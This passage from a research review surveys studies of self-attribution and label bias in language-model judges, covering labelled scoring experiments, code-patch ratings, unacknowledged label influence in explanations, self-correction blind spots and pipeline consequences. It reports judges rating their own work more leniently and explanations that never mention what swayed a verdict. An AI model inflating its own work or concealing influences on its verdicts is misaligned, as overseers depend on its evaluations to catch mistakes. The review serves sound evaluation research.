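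Chae and colleagues also take the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. This is a weak test, because perplexity depends heavily on wording and every selection used sentences from the same pool, which none of the judges had written for the task. The experiment may therefore have removed the kind of familiarity that Wataoka and colleagues measured. It probably also made recognition harder, since a judge saw one selection at a time and had no examples to compare it with.

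The result is more useful for understanding the selection confound in the neutral-trait experiment. The story selections suggest that models have different tastes, which could raise a chosen option's score with one evaluator and lower it with another.

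## Telling the judge who made the selection

In the story experiment, ten judges showed no consistent preference for their own selections when rating blind. Chae and colleagues then had the same judges rate some of the selections again under the labels "your own selection" and "another language model".

### Separating the label from the source

Every judge rated its own selections and other models' selections under both labels, which gives four conditions. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

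| Who really made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by more than 0.4 points, while the true source changed it by 0.02 at most. Chae and colleagues estimated these effects with

score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × actual + β_LA × (label × actual) + judge + selection + error

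where "label" distinguishes the two labels and "actual" the two true sources. The label effect β_L was +0.43 (p < .001). The effect of the true source (β_A = +0.02) and the interaction (β_LA = −0.01) were not significant, so the label mattered about equally whether it was true or false. It raised scores on all four criteria, from +0.29 for coherence to +0.57 for how much the story constraints depended on one another.

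Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had scored almost equally in the blind experiment. Their overall averages could differ by at most 0.25 points and their scores on each criterion by at most 1 point. For example, a selection with scores of 5, 4, 5 and 6 could be paired with one that scored 4, 5, 5 and 6, but not with one that scored 3, 5, 5 and 7, even though the average is the same. Each judge had 40 pairs, for a total of 400 across all judges, and rated every selection three times under each label.

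The label effect doesn't depend on the matching, because it compares the same selection under two labels. Matching makes the true sources comparable, so that a judge's own selections don't get higher scores just because they are better. Chae and colleagues chose pairs that the judge already rated alike, so the tiny effect of the true source isn't new evidence against self-preference. They treat this result as a check that the matching worked.

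The labels also left out the models' names to avoid a second influence on the judge. If a prompt says that Claude made a selection, a judge may respond to Claude's reputation as well as to whether the selection is its own. Both labels describe a selection made by a model, so they differ only in whether that model is the judge or another one.

### Higher scores for one label, lower scores for the other

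A gap of 0.43 could mean that judges overrate work they believe is their own, underrate work they believe is someone else's, or both. Chae and colleagues therefore compared each labelled score with the judge's blind score for the same selection. The last column below is the difference between the first two.

| Judge | Change with self-label | Change with other-label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.131 | −0.523 | 0.654 |
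| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.175 | −0.444 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.147 | −0.386 | 0.533 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.081 | −0.265 | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.443 | +0.101 | 0.342 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.126 | −0.195 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 | −0.340 | 0.321 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 | 0.298 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 | 0.192 |

Six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably changed only the scores of selections labelled as their own, which they raised. GPT-5.5 reliably changed only the scores of those labelled as another model's, which it lowered. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but it lowered the scores of selections labelled as another model's more.

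All ten gaps are positive. If we treat each judge as a single observation, the average gap has a standard error of about 0.05, so this result doesn't depend on assuming that all judges share one effect. Excluding the two judges that barely distinguished between selections raises the label effect slightly, to +0.47, so the result doesn't depend on them either.

It is less certain how much of the gap is a rise and how much is a fall. On average, the self-label added 0.15 points and the other-label removed 0.28, which suggests that the penalty is the larger part. But the labelled prompt added more than the author's identity to the blind one. The self-label, for example, came in a sentence saying that the selection had been made earlier as the most useful for writing a story. Such a sentence might shift a judge's scores whichever author it names, as Llama 4 Maverick's fall under both labels suggests.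 If it lowered GPT-5.5's scores by 0.18, authorship alone would account for about +0.16 under one label and −0.16 under the other, and GPT-5.5 would belong with the six symmetrical judges. A prompt with the same sentence but no author would be a better baseline.

The other-label also mentions a language model, and the self-label doesn't. A judge biased against machine-made stories might lower its score whenever the label mentions a language model, with or without the word "another". Testing labels such as "another evaluator" or "a human editor" would show how much of the penalty depends on someone else having made the selection.

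Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the clearest case against the idea that the judges had a good reason to prefer their own selections. In the blind experiment, it scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than other models' selections, yet it has the largest label gap in the table. If it had been using accurate knowledge of how well it selects, the self-label should have lowered its scores.

### Research proposals and the reversal for feasibility

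Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with full-length texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals on three topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them in a uniform style. The judges scored the proposals from 1 to 10, first blind and then with true and false labels. This experiment had 85 pairs, matched only on the blind overall score.

| Criterion | Effect of the self-label | p |
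|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 | < .001 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | .003 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | < .001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 | .202 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | .016 |

The true source again had no significant effect. The overall effect of the label was about 2% of the possible score range, much smaller than the roughly 7% in the story experiment. The experiments differ in their criteria as well as their material, so we can't tell whether judges are less sensitive to labels when they have a full text to assess.

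The negative effect on feasibility means the self-label doesn't simply make a judge more generous. One possible explanation is that novel proposals are often less feasible, so a judge that sees a proposal as more original may also expect it to be harder to carry out. The self-label would then affect the scores by changing how the judge understands the proposal. Chae and colleagues don't test this explanation, and with five criteria, one result at p = .016 is only moderate evidence of a reversal.

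If the reversal is real, subtracting a fixed amount from every self-labelled score to correct the bias would worsen it in the feasibility scores. An average over several criteria could also look unbiased because a rise in one cancelled a fall in another.

### Names and reputations

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) used model names, which Chae and colleagues avoided. ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post for each of ten titles. All three then voted for the best post under each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this with the posts unlabelled, with the writers' true names, and with two sets of false names.

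The name "Claude" generally raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the post. The effect is easiest to see in the share of votes that each judge gave to its own posts:

| Judge | No name | Its own name | The name "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

The second column is higher than the first only for Claude, so the judges did not all favour posts that carried their own name. Gemini gave its own posts a quarter as many votes under its own name as it had without names, but their share rose to 51.4% when they carried the name "Claude". Claude still gave its own posts 54.2% of its votes when they carried the name "ChatGPT".

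To separate reputation from a preference for oneself, we can write the effect of a name on a judge's score as

effect of the name = R + S

where R is the name's reputation, which can affect any judge, and S is an extra effect that occurs only when the name is the judge's own. Other judges' reactions to the name provide an estimate of R. When the true names appeared, Claude gave its own posts 13.3 points more of the vote, and ChatGPT gave Claude's posts 11 points more. If the name has the same reputation with both judges, S is only about 2 points. What looks like Claude favouring itself could be mostly a good opinion of Claude that ChatGPT shares.

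This is a rough calculation, because the posts competed for the same votes. Once Claude saw the name on Gemini's posts, it gave them no votes, so the votes they lost went to the other two authors. Part of Claude's 13.3 points may therefore come from the penalty on "Gemini". The separate ratings avoid this problem, and showing names changed them by at most 12 percentage points, compared with up to 50 for votes. Ratings of informativeness changed most, and ratings of conciseness hardly changed. Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests, and repeated votes on thirty short posts can't show how well the result applies to other texts.

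Reputation can't explain the story experiment in the same way, because "your own selection" doesn't name a model. A judge could still connect "your own" with what it has learned about itself, so reputation may have a small effect. But Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its scores when the label said "your own selection", while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its scores for posts labeled with its own name. We would expect this contrast if "your own" and "Gemini" affect judges differently, but the models and tasks also differ, so this is not a controlled comparison.

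### Experts, people and machines

Some labels describe a type of author instead of a particular one. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, from the ELI5 dataset, and 100 pairs of short stories, from LitBench. The prompt labeled one text as written by a human and the other as written by an LLM, for example, and the judge picked the better one. The researchers then swapped the labels.

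Their measure is how much more often the judge picks the first text when it has the favoured label than when the second text has it. For the answers, GPT-4o picked the first text in 62 of 100 pairs when the labels were "expert" and "unknown source", and in 44 when they were reversed, a shift of 18 points. The other shifts were:

- 3 to 14 points for "human" over "unknown source"
- 4 to 22 points for "human" over "LLM"
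- 4 or 5 points for "LLM" over "unknown source"

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank authors in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown, but the evidence is stronger for some parts of this ranking than for others. They tested the "expert" label only with GPT-4o and only on the answers, and never directly against "human". They place it first because it beat "unknown source" by more than "human" did (18 points against 7). When "LLM" was compared with "unknown source", a shift of 4 points was a net change of four verdicts in 100. Even if all the changes went the same way, a simple sign test gives p = .125. Both judges favored "LLM" on both datasets, which is some support, but no single result establishes that "LLM" ranks above "unknown source".

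Newer models are also sensitive to a human label. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 150 health questions with answers by professionals or GPT-4o, and labelled each answer "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated". All eight judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated the same answers as more trustworthy under the human label, and most of the differences were significant. Forty people also rated the answers as more trustworthy under the human label, with an average of 3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.67 under the AI label.

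The judges also gave higher ratings to answers that GPT-4o had actually written, whichever label they carried, but they marked down answers labelled as machine-written. A preference for familiar text can't explain the label penalty, because the words stayed the same when the label changed. The penalty isn't self-preference either, since a judge that identified with AI in general should have favoured the AI label.

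Sun and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes when a model computes its next output. In six open models, they divided the attention on the label and on the answer by the number of tokens in each, then calculated

log ratio = log(attention per label token / attention per answer token)

The result was above zero for every model, and higher for the human label than for the AI label. This doesn't mean that the label received more attention overall than the answer. If a 5-token label receives 10% of the attention and a 200-token answer receives 40%, each label token gets ten times as much as each answer token, but the answer gets four times as much in total.

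A meaningless label, "[TAG]", attracted even more attention than the human label, so dense attention to a label isn't a measure of trust in it. Sun and colleagues also warn that attention only correlates with the judgement. The change in the ratings is stronger evidence that the label matters.

Whether that change is an error is debatable, because the judges were rating how trustworthy a health answer was, and a reader who can't check the medicine has reason to care who wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked how logically accurate comments on news stories were, which should not depend on who wrote them. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. The labels attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help, and a fifth version gave no author.

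The 505 people in the study were much more lenient towards fallacies with a human label. They rated fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 on average when the label was "human" and 3.37 when it was "human with AI assistance", compared with 2.40 to 2.59 in the other conditions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not show this pattern. The label had a small overall effect on their ratings (F = 7.16), but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

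GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain why labels mattered more for the health answers. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. A judge can find a fallacy in the comment itself, whereas a label has more room to influence a score for trustworthiness or a story's promise. But Nahar and colleagues didn't test a label that named the judge as the comment's author, so their result doesn't rule out a self/other effect on questions of logic.

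### Whether judges mention the label

If judges' explanations mentioned when a label had influenced a verdict, a person could read them to find the affected verdicts. Explanations do sometimes disclose a reliance on signs of authority. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. A citation is part of the answer, however, and a judge may treat it as a legitimate strength.

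In the 2025 study of experts, humans and LLMs, no explanation mentioned a label. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label, including the author's age and education and the date of the text. For the stories, swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels shifted verdicts by 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 45 points (Gemma 3 27B). Only 1.5% of Gemma's explanations mentioned the source, and none of the other five judges' explanations did.

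A low rate of acknowledgement may only mean that the labels rarely changed the verdict, so it is fairer to compare it with how often they did. Gemma's figures give a minimum. A shift of 45 points means that at least 45 of the 100 pairs got a different verdict after the swap. In each of those pairs, one of the two verdicts must differ from the one Gemma would have given without labels. So the labels changed at least 45 of 200 verdicts, or 22.5%, while 1.5% of Gemma's explanations mentioned them.

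The prompt may have contributed to this omission. Judges had to give the verdict first and then briefly explain why the chosen text was better, which encourages them to name strengths of the text. Asking whether anything besides the text had affected the verdict would test more directly whether judges can report the influence.

How often a judge mentions a label is also a poor guide to how much the label affects its verdicts. On the everyday answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned labels giving the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping them shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. When the labels dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, it mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations, and swapping them shifted its verdicts by 32 points. On the stories, it mentioned the dates in only 5% of its explanations, but swapping them still shifted its verdicts by 29 points.

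*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied what happens to a judge's explanation when the label changes but the verdict doesn't. In most of the tests, five small open models compared two summaries that one LLM had written as paraphrases of each other. The labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to an older summarisation program. The judges saw the pairs without labels, with true labels, with reversed labels and with an uninformative badge.

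Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations differed from the blind ones by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tapwal and colleagues interpret this as substantial rewriting to suit the label, but the figure is hard to accept as it stands. They define the distance as

(1 − cos) / 2

where cos measures how similar the two explanations are in meaning, from −1 to 1. A distance of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5, which would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. In another test, which made one summary wordier, the same judges' distances were only 0.14 to 0.18. The higher figures may really be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

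A second measure is whether an explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the opposite one. Mistral 7B's explanations were closer to the favoured label about 43% of the time, the highest rate of the five judges. Explanations unrelated to the labels might be closer to the favoured one about 50% of the time, so without the same measurement for blind explanations, these rates don't show that the judges adapted their reasons to the label.

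When Tapwal and colleagues first showed the judges reversed labels and then gave them the true ones, the judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. The correction itself may have caused some of these changes. Being told that earlier information was wrong can sound like a request to reconsider, and Gemma 3 12B overreacted to objections in the experiments on factual questions. Tapwal and colleagues could test this by correcting an irrelevant detail, such as the date of the document, and counting how many verdicts change.

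## Choosing and rating in the same conversation

The labels in the previous section stated who had made a selection or written a text. A conversation can also imply this through where the text appears. Khullar and colleagues had models rate patches, pieces of code meant to fix a fault in a program, in three layouts:

- the patch appears in the user's message in a new conversation, as "a proposed code patch"
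- the patch appears in the model's previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating
- the user asks for a patch and a rating together, and the model gives both in one reply

The new conversation is the baseline, because nothing in it suggests that the model wrote the patch, even if it did. The previous-turn layout makes any patch look like the model's own, including one by another model, without naming an author. The single-reply layout adds a small explicit label, since the prompt asks the model to rate "your patch".

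The paper describes the single-reply setup inconsistently. In the methods section, the model writes and rates a patch in one reply, but in the limitations section, the patches come from runs in which nobody had asked for a rating. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that using such patches may make the effect look smaller than it would be in real use.

### Rating every option before and after choosing

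With multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare the option a model picked with the ones it rejected. The model rates every option from 0 to 10, picks one, and rates them all again. Khullar and colleagues used 1,200 MMLU questions on mathematics, chemistry, biology and physics, 1,000 invented questions with no right answer, and 600 questions on ethics. For the ethics questions, the model rated how harmful each option was.

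A model sometimes has good reason to rate an option higher the second time. It may give option B a 6, solve the problem while choosing, and then give B a 9 because it now knows that B is right. The unanswerable questions help because they have no right option, so further thought can't justify more confidence in any option.

Anchoring is another possible cause of a rise. Here it means that a model rates an option higher because that option appears in the answer, whether or not the model would have picked it. To measure this, experimenters can write each of the other options into the answer in turn and see how much it gains. Support for the model's own choice is then

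(gain of the option the model picked) − (average gain of the other options in the same position)

Suppose a model picks B, and B's rating rises by 2 points. If A, C and D also rise by 2 points when each takes B's place, anchoring explains the whole rise. If they rise by only 0.5, the other 1.5 points of B's rise are specific to the option the model picked.

Part of that 1.5-point rise could still come from the selection confound. A second set of ratings, collected in a new conversation with no choice in between, would show how much.

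An earlier version of the paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), gives the share of questions on which ratings moved for or against the model's own choice. For ethics, a move in favour means the model rated its choice as less harmful.

| Questions | Layout | For its choice | Against its choice | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Single reply | 65.0% | 29.9% | 5.1% |
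| Ethics | Single reply | 70.4% | 21.9% | 8.3% |
| Ethics | Previous turn | 48.0% | 40.8% | 15.2% |

If the ratings only fluctuated at random, about as many would fall as rise. In the single reply, far more moved in favour of the model's choice. In the previous-turn layout, the difference is 7.2 percentage points, but the figures in that row add up to 104%, so at least one of them is wrong. If the whole error is in the 48.0% figure, the difference is only 3.2 points.

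These shares don't show how far the ratings moved, and neither version of the paper gives figures for the unchosen options in its text or tables, so we can't tell from the published numbers how much of the shift is anchoring. The earlier version reports that models became highly confident in their answers to the unanswerable questions. Further thought would be hard to accept as a justification for that confidence, but anchoring could also produce it.

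### Passing and failing patches

Code can be judged more objectively, because a program's tests can show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues took bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, and kept those that a weaker model had failed to fix. Each model wrote a patch in a single attempt and rated its correctness on a 10-point scale. The official tests determined whether the patch passed.

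The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(passing rated higher) + ½P(equal ratings)

An AUROC of 1 means that every passing patch is rated above every failing one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If two passing patches get ratings of 8 and 9 and two failing patches get 3 and 5, the AUROC is 1. If the failing patches get 5 and 8 instead, the passing patch is rated higher in three of the four pairs and tied in the fourth, so the AUROC falls to 3.5/4, or 0.875.

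When models rated their own patches, the results were:

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Same reply as the rating | 0.89 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 |

A failing patch got a higher rating than a passing one in about 1 of 100 pairs in the new conversation, 11 in the single reply and 8 in the previous-turn layout, with each tie counted as half an error.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding the same number of points to every patch would not change it. It fell because the ratings changed unequally, and Khullar and colleagues found that failing patches gained most. The scale's upper limit may explain part of this, since a passing patch with a 9 can gain only one more point. But overrating a failing patch is a more serious error than overrating a passing one.

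In the new conversation, the model had the same knowledge and blind spots, yet its ratings separated its good patches from its bad ones almost perfectly. So the fall here can't come from one mistake in the model's reasoning causing both a wrong answer and a vote for it, which earlier comparisons of judges' answers raised as a possibility.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these values, and the baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high. In an online discussion of a summary by Khullar and colleagues, a reader noticed that almost all the other models seemed to score GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. The reader asked whether the ratings were very informative. The high baseline and this observation are compatible if the ratings distinguish good patches from bad ones by the same model but are unreliable for comparing patches by different models. Still,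 they are a reason to want a separate AUROC for each model.

### Patches by other models

The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when the assistant's turn contained another model's patch. This helps rule out the explanation that models were lenient because a follow-up question sounds less demanding than a request to review a patch in a new conversation. If the wording had made them lenient, they should have been lenient towards any patch in that position.

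Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for other models' patches in both the single-reply and previous-turn layouts, but it isn't clear which models they compared. The main text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater throughout, while a figure caption says that GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the two conditions differed in which model did the rating as well as in whether it had written the patches, and Claude may simply be better at judging them. A comparison of many pairs of models provides stronger evidence, as ratings generally rose most from the baseline to the previous-turn layout when the rater had written the patch.

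Another reader of the summary asked whether the evaluator seeing the content twice could cause part of the effect. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the published prompt for the previous-turn layout contains the patch only once, and repetition should also have helped other models' patches.

In the baseline layout, Khullar and colleagues found little sign that models rated their own patches more leniently than other models' patches. The bias seems to occur only when the model wrote the patch and the patch appears in the model's turn. They infer that models recognise their own work in some way, but familiarity could also explain the result.

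Longer reasoning sometimes weakened the bias, but not reliably. This was tested with only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and only on ratings of security risk. When the bias did weaken, it was perhaps because the conversation looked less like what the model had actually produced. Longer reasoning might also weaken the bias in correctness ratings, but that wasn't tested.

### How weak is the effect of an explicit label?

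Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit labels in the baseline layout. The prompt attributed a patch to the model, attributed it to another model or did not mention an author. Each model's average scores typically differed by no more than 0.5 points across these prompts on a 10-point scale, an effect they call very weak. This seems to contradict the significant shift of 0.43 points that Chae and colleagues found on a scale from 1 to 7.

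As shares of the available range, the two figures are

0.5 / 10 = 5%

0.43 / (7 − 1) ≈ 7%

The results are much closer than the descriptions suggest. "Significant" means chance is an unlikely explanation, and with 4,800 ratings Chae and colleagues could detect a fairly small effect. "Very weak" describes the effect of explicit labels relative to the larger effect of layout in the same study.

The figures also measure different things. Chae and colleagues estimated the average difference between two labels, whereas 0.5 points is roughly the largest spread that Khullar and colleagues usually saw among their prompts. Khullar and colleagues don't report whether the self-label consistently produced the most favourable rating, so its average advantage could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. Chae and colleagues' 2% effect for research proposals is within this range.

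Part of any real difference could come from the task. Khullar and colleagues measured how labels affected risk ratings of insecure patches, and a judge can find a security flaw in the code itself, much as it can find a fallacy in a comment.

Measuring an effect as a share of the rating scale is also crude, because judges may use only part of the scale. In Chae and colleagues' data, the label had its largest effect, 0.57 points, on scores for how much the story constraints depended on one another. Those scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the effect was about 0.36 standard deviations. Khullar and colleagues don't report the spread of their patch ratings, so a comparable figure can't be calculated for the patches.

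The two studies are compatible if explicit labels have a small effect that varies by task, and placing a model's own work in its previous turn has a larger one. Researchers could test this directly by putting the same patches in both layouts and attributing them either to the model or to another model. If telling the model that another model wrote the patch removed the bias in the previous-turn layout, that layout probably causes the bias by implying authorship. If the bias remained, the position of the text would matter even when the model had been told that the work wasn't its own.

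### Errors in a model's own turn

Where an error appears in a conversation can also affect whether a model corrects it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the user asks for the answer to 1 + 1. The model corrected the statement "The answer is 3" when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without a correction when the statement was in its own reply.

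Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when an error is in the user's message, but only 20% when the same error is in its own turn, its blind spot is 75%. The model can correct many of these errors in the user's message, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it misses them in its own turn.

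The tests included 286 very easy questions, 1,313 mathematics problems with inserted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with errors that language models had made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks such as logical deduction and tracking objects, the average was 62.8%.

The two positions differ in more than apparent authorship. A user's false statement invites a response, while a model that has just stated an answer would normally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate a speaker's role from the position of the text, so limits the claims to conversational role.

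The blind spot seems to arise partly because models have not learned to interrupt themselves. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. In the five datasets of ordinary training conversations that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words of this kind, compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning examples. Models trained to reason at length had small or even negative blind spots, so the 64.5% figure probably doesn't apply to today's leading systems when they reason before answering.

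Whether an error appears in the model's turn or the user's also seems to affect whether the model corrects it. In two small models, Tsui compared the activations for an error in the model's turn with those for the same error in the user's message. Shifting the activations towards the user-message pattern generally made the models correct more errors in their own turn. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, which suggests that it works through a different mechanism.

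Tsui found a large effect with errors that experimenters had inserted, which seems to conflict with the code results, where Khullar and colleagues found little bias towards patches that the rater hadn't written. This may be because Tsui's models had to correct errors without being asked, while Khullar's were asked directly for a rating. The earlier test with even numbers offers some support for this explanation, because the model corrected most of the wrong answers that experimenters had attributed to it. A direct question may be enough to make a model check text placed in its own turn, even if it remains lenient towards work it really produced.

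Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of these when the same error appeared in a user's message, so they had the knowledge to correct at least this share of their mistakes. This share is far below the 64.5% figure, which measures a relative gap on mostly inserted errors.

Later work has tried to explain the blind spot and avoid it. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical theory in which a word such as "Wait" must exceed a threshold to trigger a correction. But wherever the theory predicts a blind spot, the threshold is zero or negative, so almost any added word should trigger a correction.

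Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model finds more errors when it reviews its work in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, each with five inserted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real errors (P) with the share of errors found (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

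The average F1 was 28.6% for a review in a new conversation, 27.1% for a single review in the original conversation, and 21.7% for a second review there. Reviews in a new conversation were significantly better than second reviews (p = .004) but not significantly better than single reviews (p = .26). Song originally reported an advantage over both, but later excluded one set of single reviews after failing to verify its records.

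The inserted errors also make this a weak test of self-attribution bias. Claude had written the original material but not the mistakes it had to find, and Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models rated work that was entirely their own.

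## Effects on automated evaluation pipelines

A biased score does no harm until a person or a program acts on it. In an automated pipeline, a program often acts on scores that nobody has checked. The damage then depends on where the choice comes in the sequence and which scores the pipeline compares afterwards. Five common designs place a judgement after a choice:

| Design | What happens first | The later judgement | What a bias could do |
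|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | A model picks applicants for interview | An evaluator scores all the applicants | Keep good applicants off the list |
| Best of several answers | A judge picks one answer out of, say, 16 | A judge grades the winner | Overstate the winner's quality |
| Self-refinement | A model decides whether to keep its own revision | The same model rates what it kept | Report progress where there is none |
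| A benchmark whose judge competes | A model writes answers | The same model grades its own and its rivals' answers | Rank the judge too high |
| A chain of agents | One agent reaches a decision | Later agents review it or build on it | Let a mistake survive every review |

In the benchmark, writing an answer takes the place of choosing between options, so the relevant bias is self-preference.

In some pipelines, the bias does not change the result. Suppose an evaluator scores only the five applicants on a shortlist, all labeled "chosen". If the label adds half a point to each score, their order stays the same. The half point matters only if the pipeline also compares them with a rejected applicant or with a fixed pass mark, such as 7 out of 10.

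This works only if every option's rating rises by the same amount. When models rated their own code in the conversation where they had written it, ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. This made the ratings less reliable, even though there were no rejected alternatives.

### How often an evaluator catches a wrong choice

A simple calculation shows what a bias of a given size does to reviews of past decisions. Suppose a decision agent picked the worse of two options, and the rejected one is truly better by d points. The evaluator scores each option separately. Each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, and the choice adds b points to the chosen option's score relative to the other's. The evaluator detects the mistake if it gives the rejected option the higher score. The difference between the two scores has a mean of d − b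 and a standard deviation of s√2, because both scores contribute noise, so

P(evaluator detects the mistake) = Φ((d − b) / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If d and s are both 1, the evaluator detects the mistake about 76% of the time with no bias, 66% with b = 0.43 and 24% with b = 2. It detects mistakes half the time when b equals d, and endorses most of them when b is greater than d.

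All these values are assumptions. Chae and colleagues found a gap of 0.43 between the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" on a seven-point scale. Their judges rated each selection alone, as in the calculation. The true gap between two options and the noise in the scores could each be larger or smaller than the one point assumed here. The value of 2 represents a large bias. It is close to the 1.9 points by which the phrase "by you" widened the gap in Tendency Scores, but Tendency Scores are not quality scores, and there is no published conversion between the two.

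The same bias makes an evaluator more likely to confirm a choice that was right, with probability Φ((d + b) / (s√2)). Suppose the decision agent is right 70% of the time, and the better option is always better by one point:

| Bias b | Detects a wrong choice | Confirms a right choice | Correct overall | Approves the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| 0.43 | 66% | 84% | 79% | 69% |
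| 2 | 24% | 98% | 76% | 92% |

The unbiased evaluator and the heavily biased one are equally accurate overall. A company that measured only its evaluator's overall accuracy against human verdicts would not notice the difference, even though the heavily biased evaluator misses three-quarters of the wrong choices. The small bias even raises overall accuracy, because the choices are usually right and some trust in them is justified. But if the second stage is meant to catch mistakes, the detection rate matters more than overall accuracy.

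The calculation may be too optimistic when the evaluator made the choice itself, because the evaluator may repeat the misjudgement that led to the wrong choice. Repeating it has the same effect as a larger b, even if the evaluator has no tendency to favour chosen options.

### Why adding judges may not help

A common response to unreliable scores is to average several judges. With n judges whose noise is independent, the noise in the average falls by a factor of √n, but a bias that all of them share stays the same:

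P(panel detects the mistake) = Φ((d − b)√n / (s√2))

| Bias b | One judge | Average of nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 98% |
| 0.43 | 66% | 89% |
| 2 | 24% | 2% |

Averaging brings the panel's score difference closer to d − b. If b is smaller than d, the panel still detects more mistakes than one judge does. If b is larger, it detects fewer, because only noise occasionally led a judge to the right answer.

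If only one of the nine judges has a bias of 2, the average bias is 2/9, or about 0.22, and the panel detects 95% of the mistakes. A mixed panel should therefore reduce self-preference more than it reduces the effect of the word "chosen", because each judge favours different work but all of them may have read that word.

### Selecting and grading with the same judge

Dietz and colleagues tested the effect of using the same LLM judge to rank search results and to evaluate the ranking. They reordered the results of search systems from a 2024 Text Retrieval Conference task using Umbrela, an LLM tool that grades how relevant a document is to a query. Human assessments showed that the reordering improved the results. But when Umbrela also graded the reordered lists, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while the same systems scored between 0.68 and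 0.72 using human labels. For the reordered systems, Umbrela's grades and the human labels differed on which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

Umbrela could produce this result without favouring its own decisions, because a list sorted by a judge's grades will score nearly perfectly under those same grades, even where they are wrong. The decision to reorder the results was sound, and only the later grade was misleading.

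Noise causes a similar problem when a judge picks the best of several answers. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, because the winner is the answer whose score has the largest positive random error. With 32 answers, the excess is about 2.1 points. A second, independent score would remove this excess but would still include any bias towards the chosen answer.

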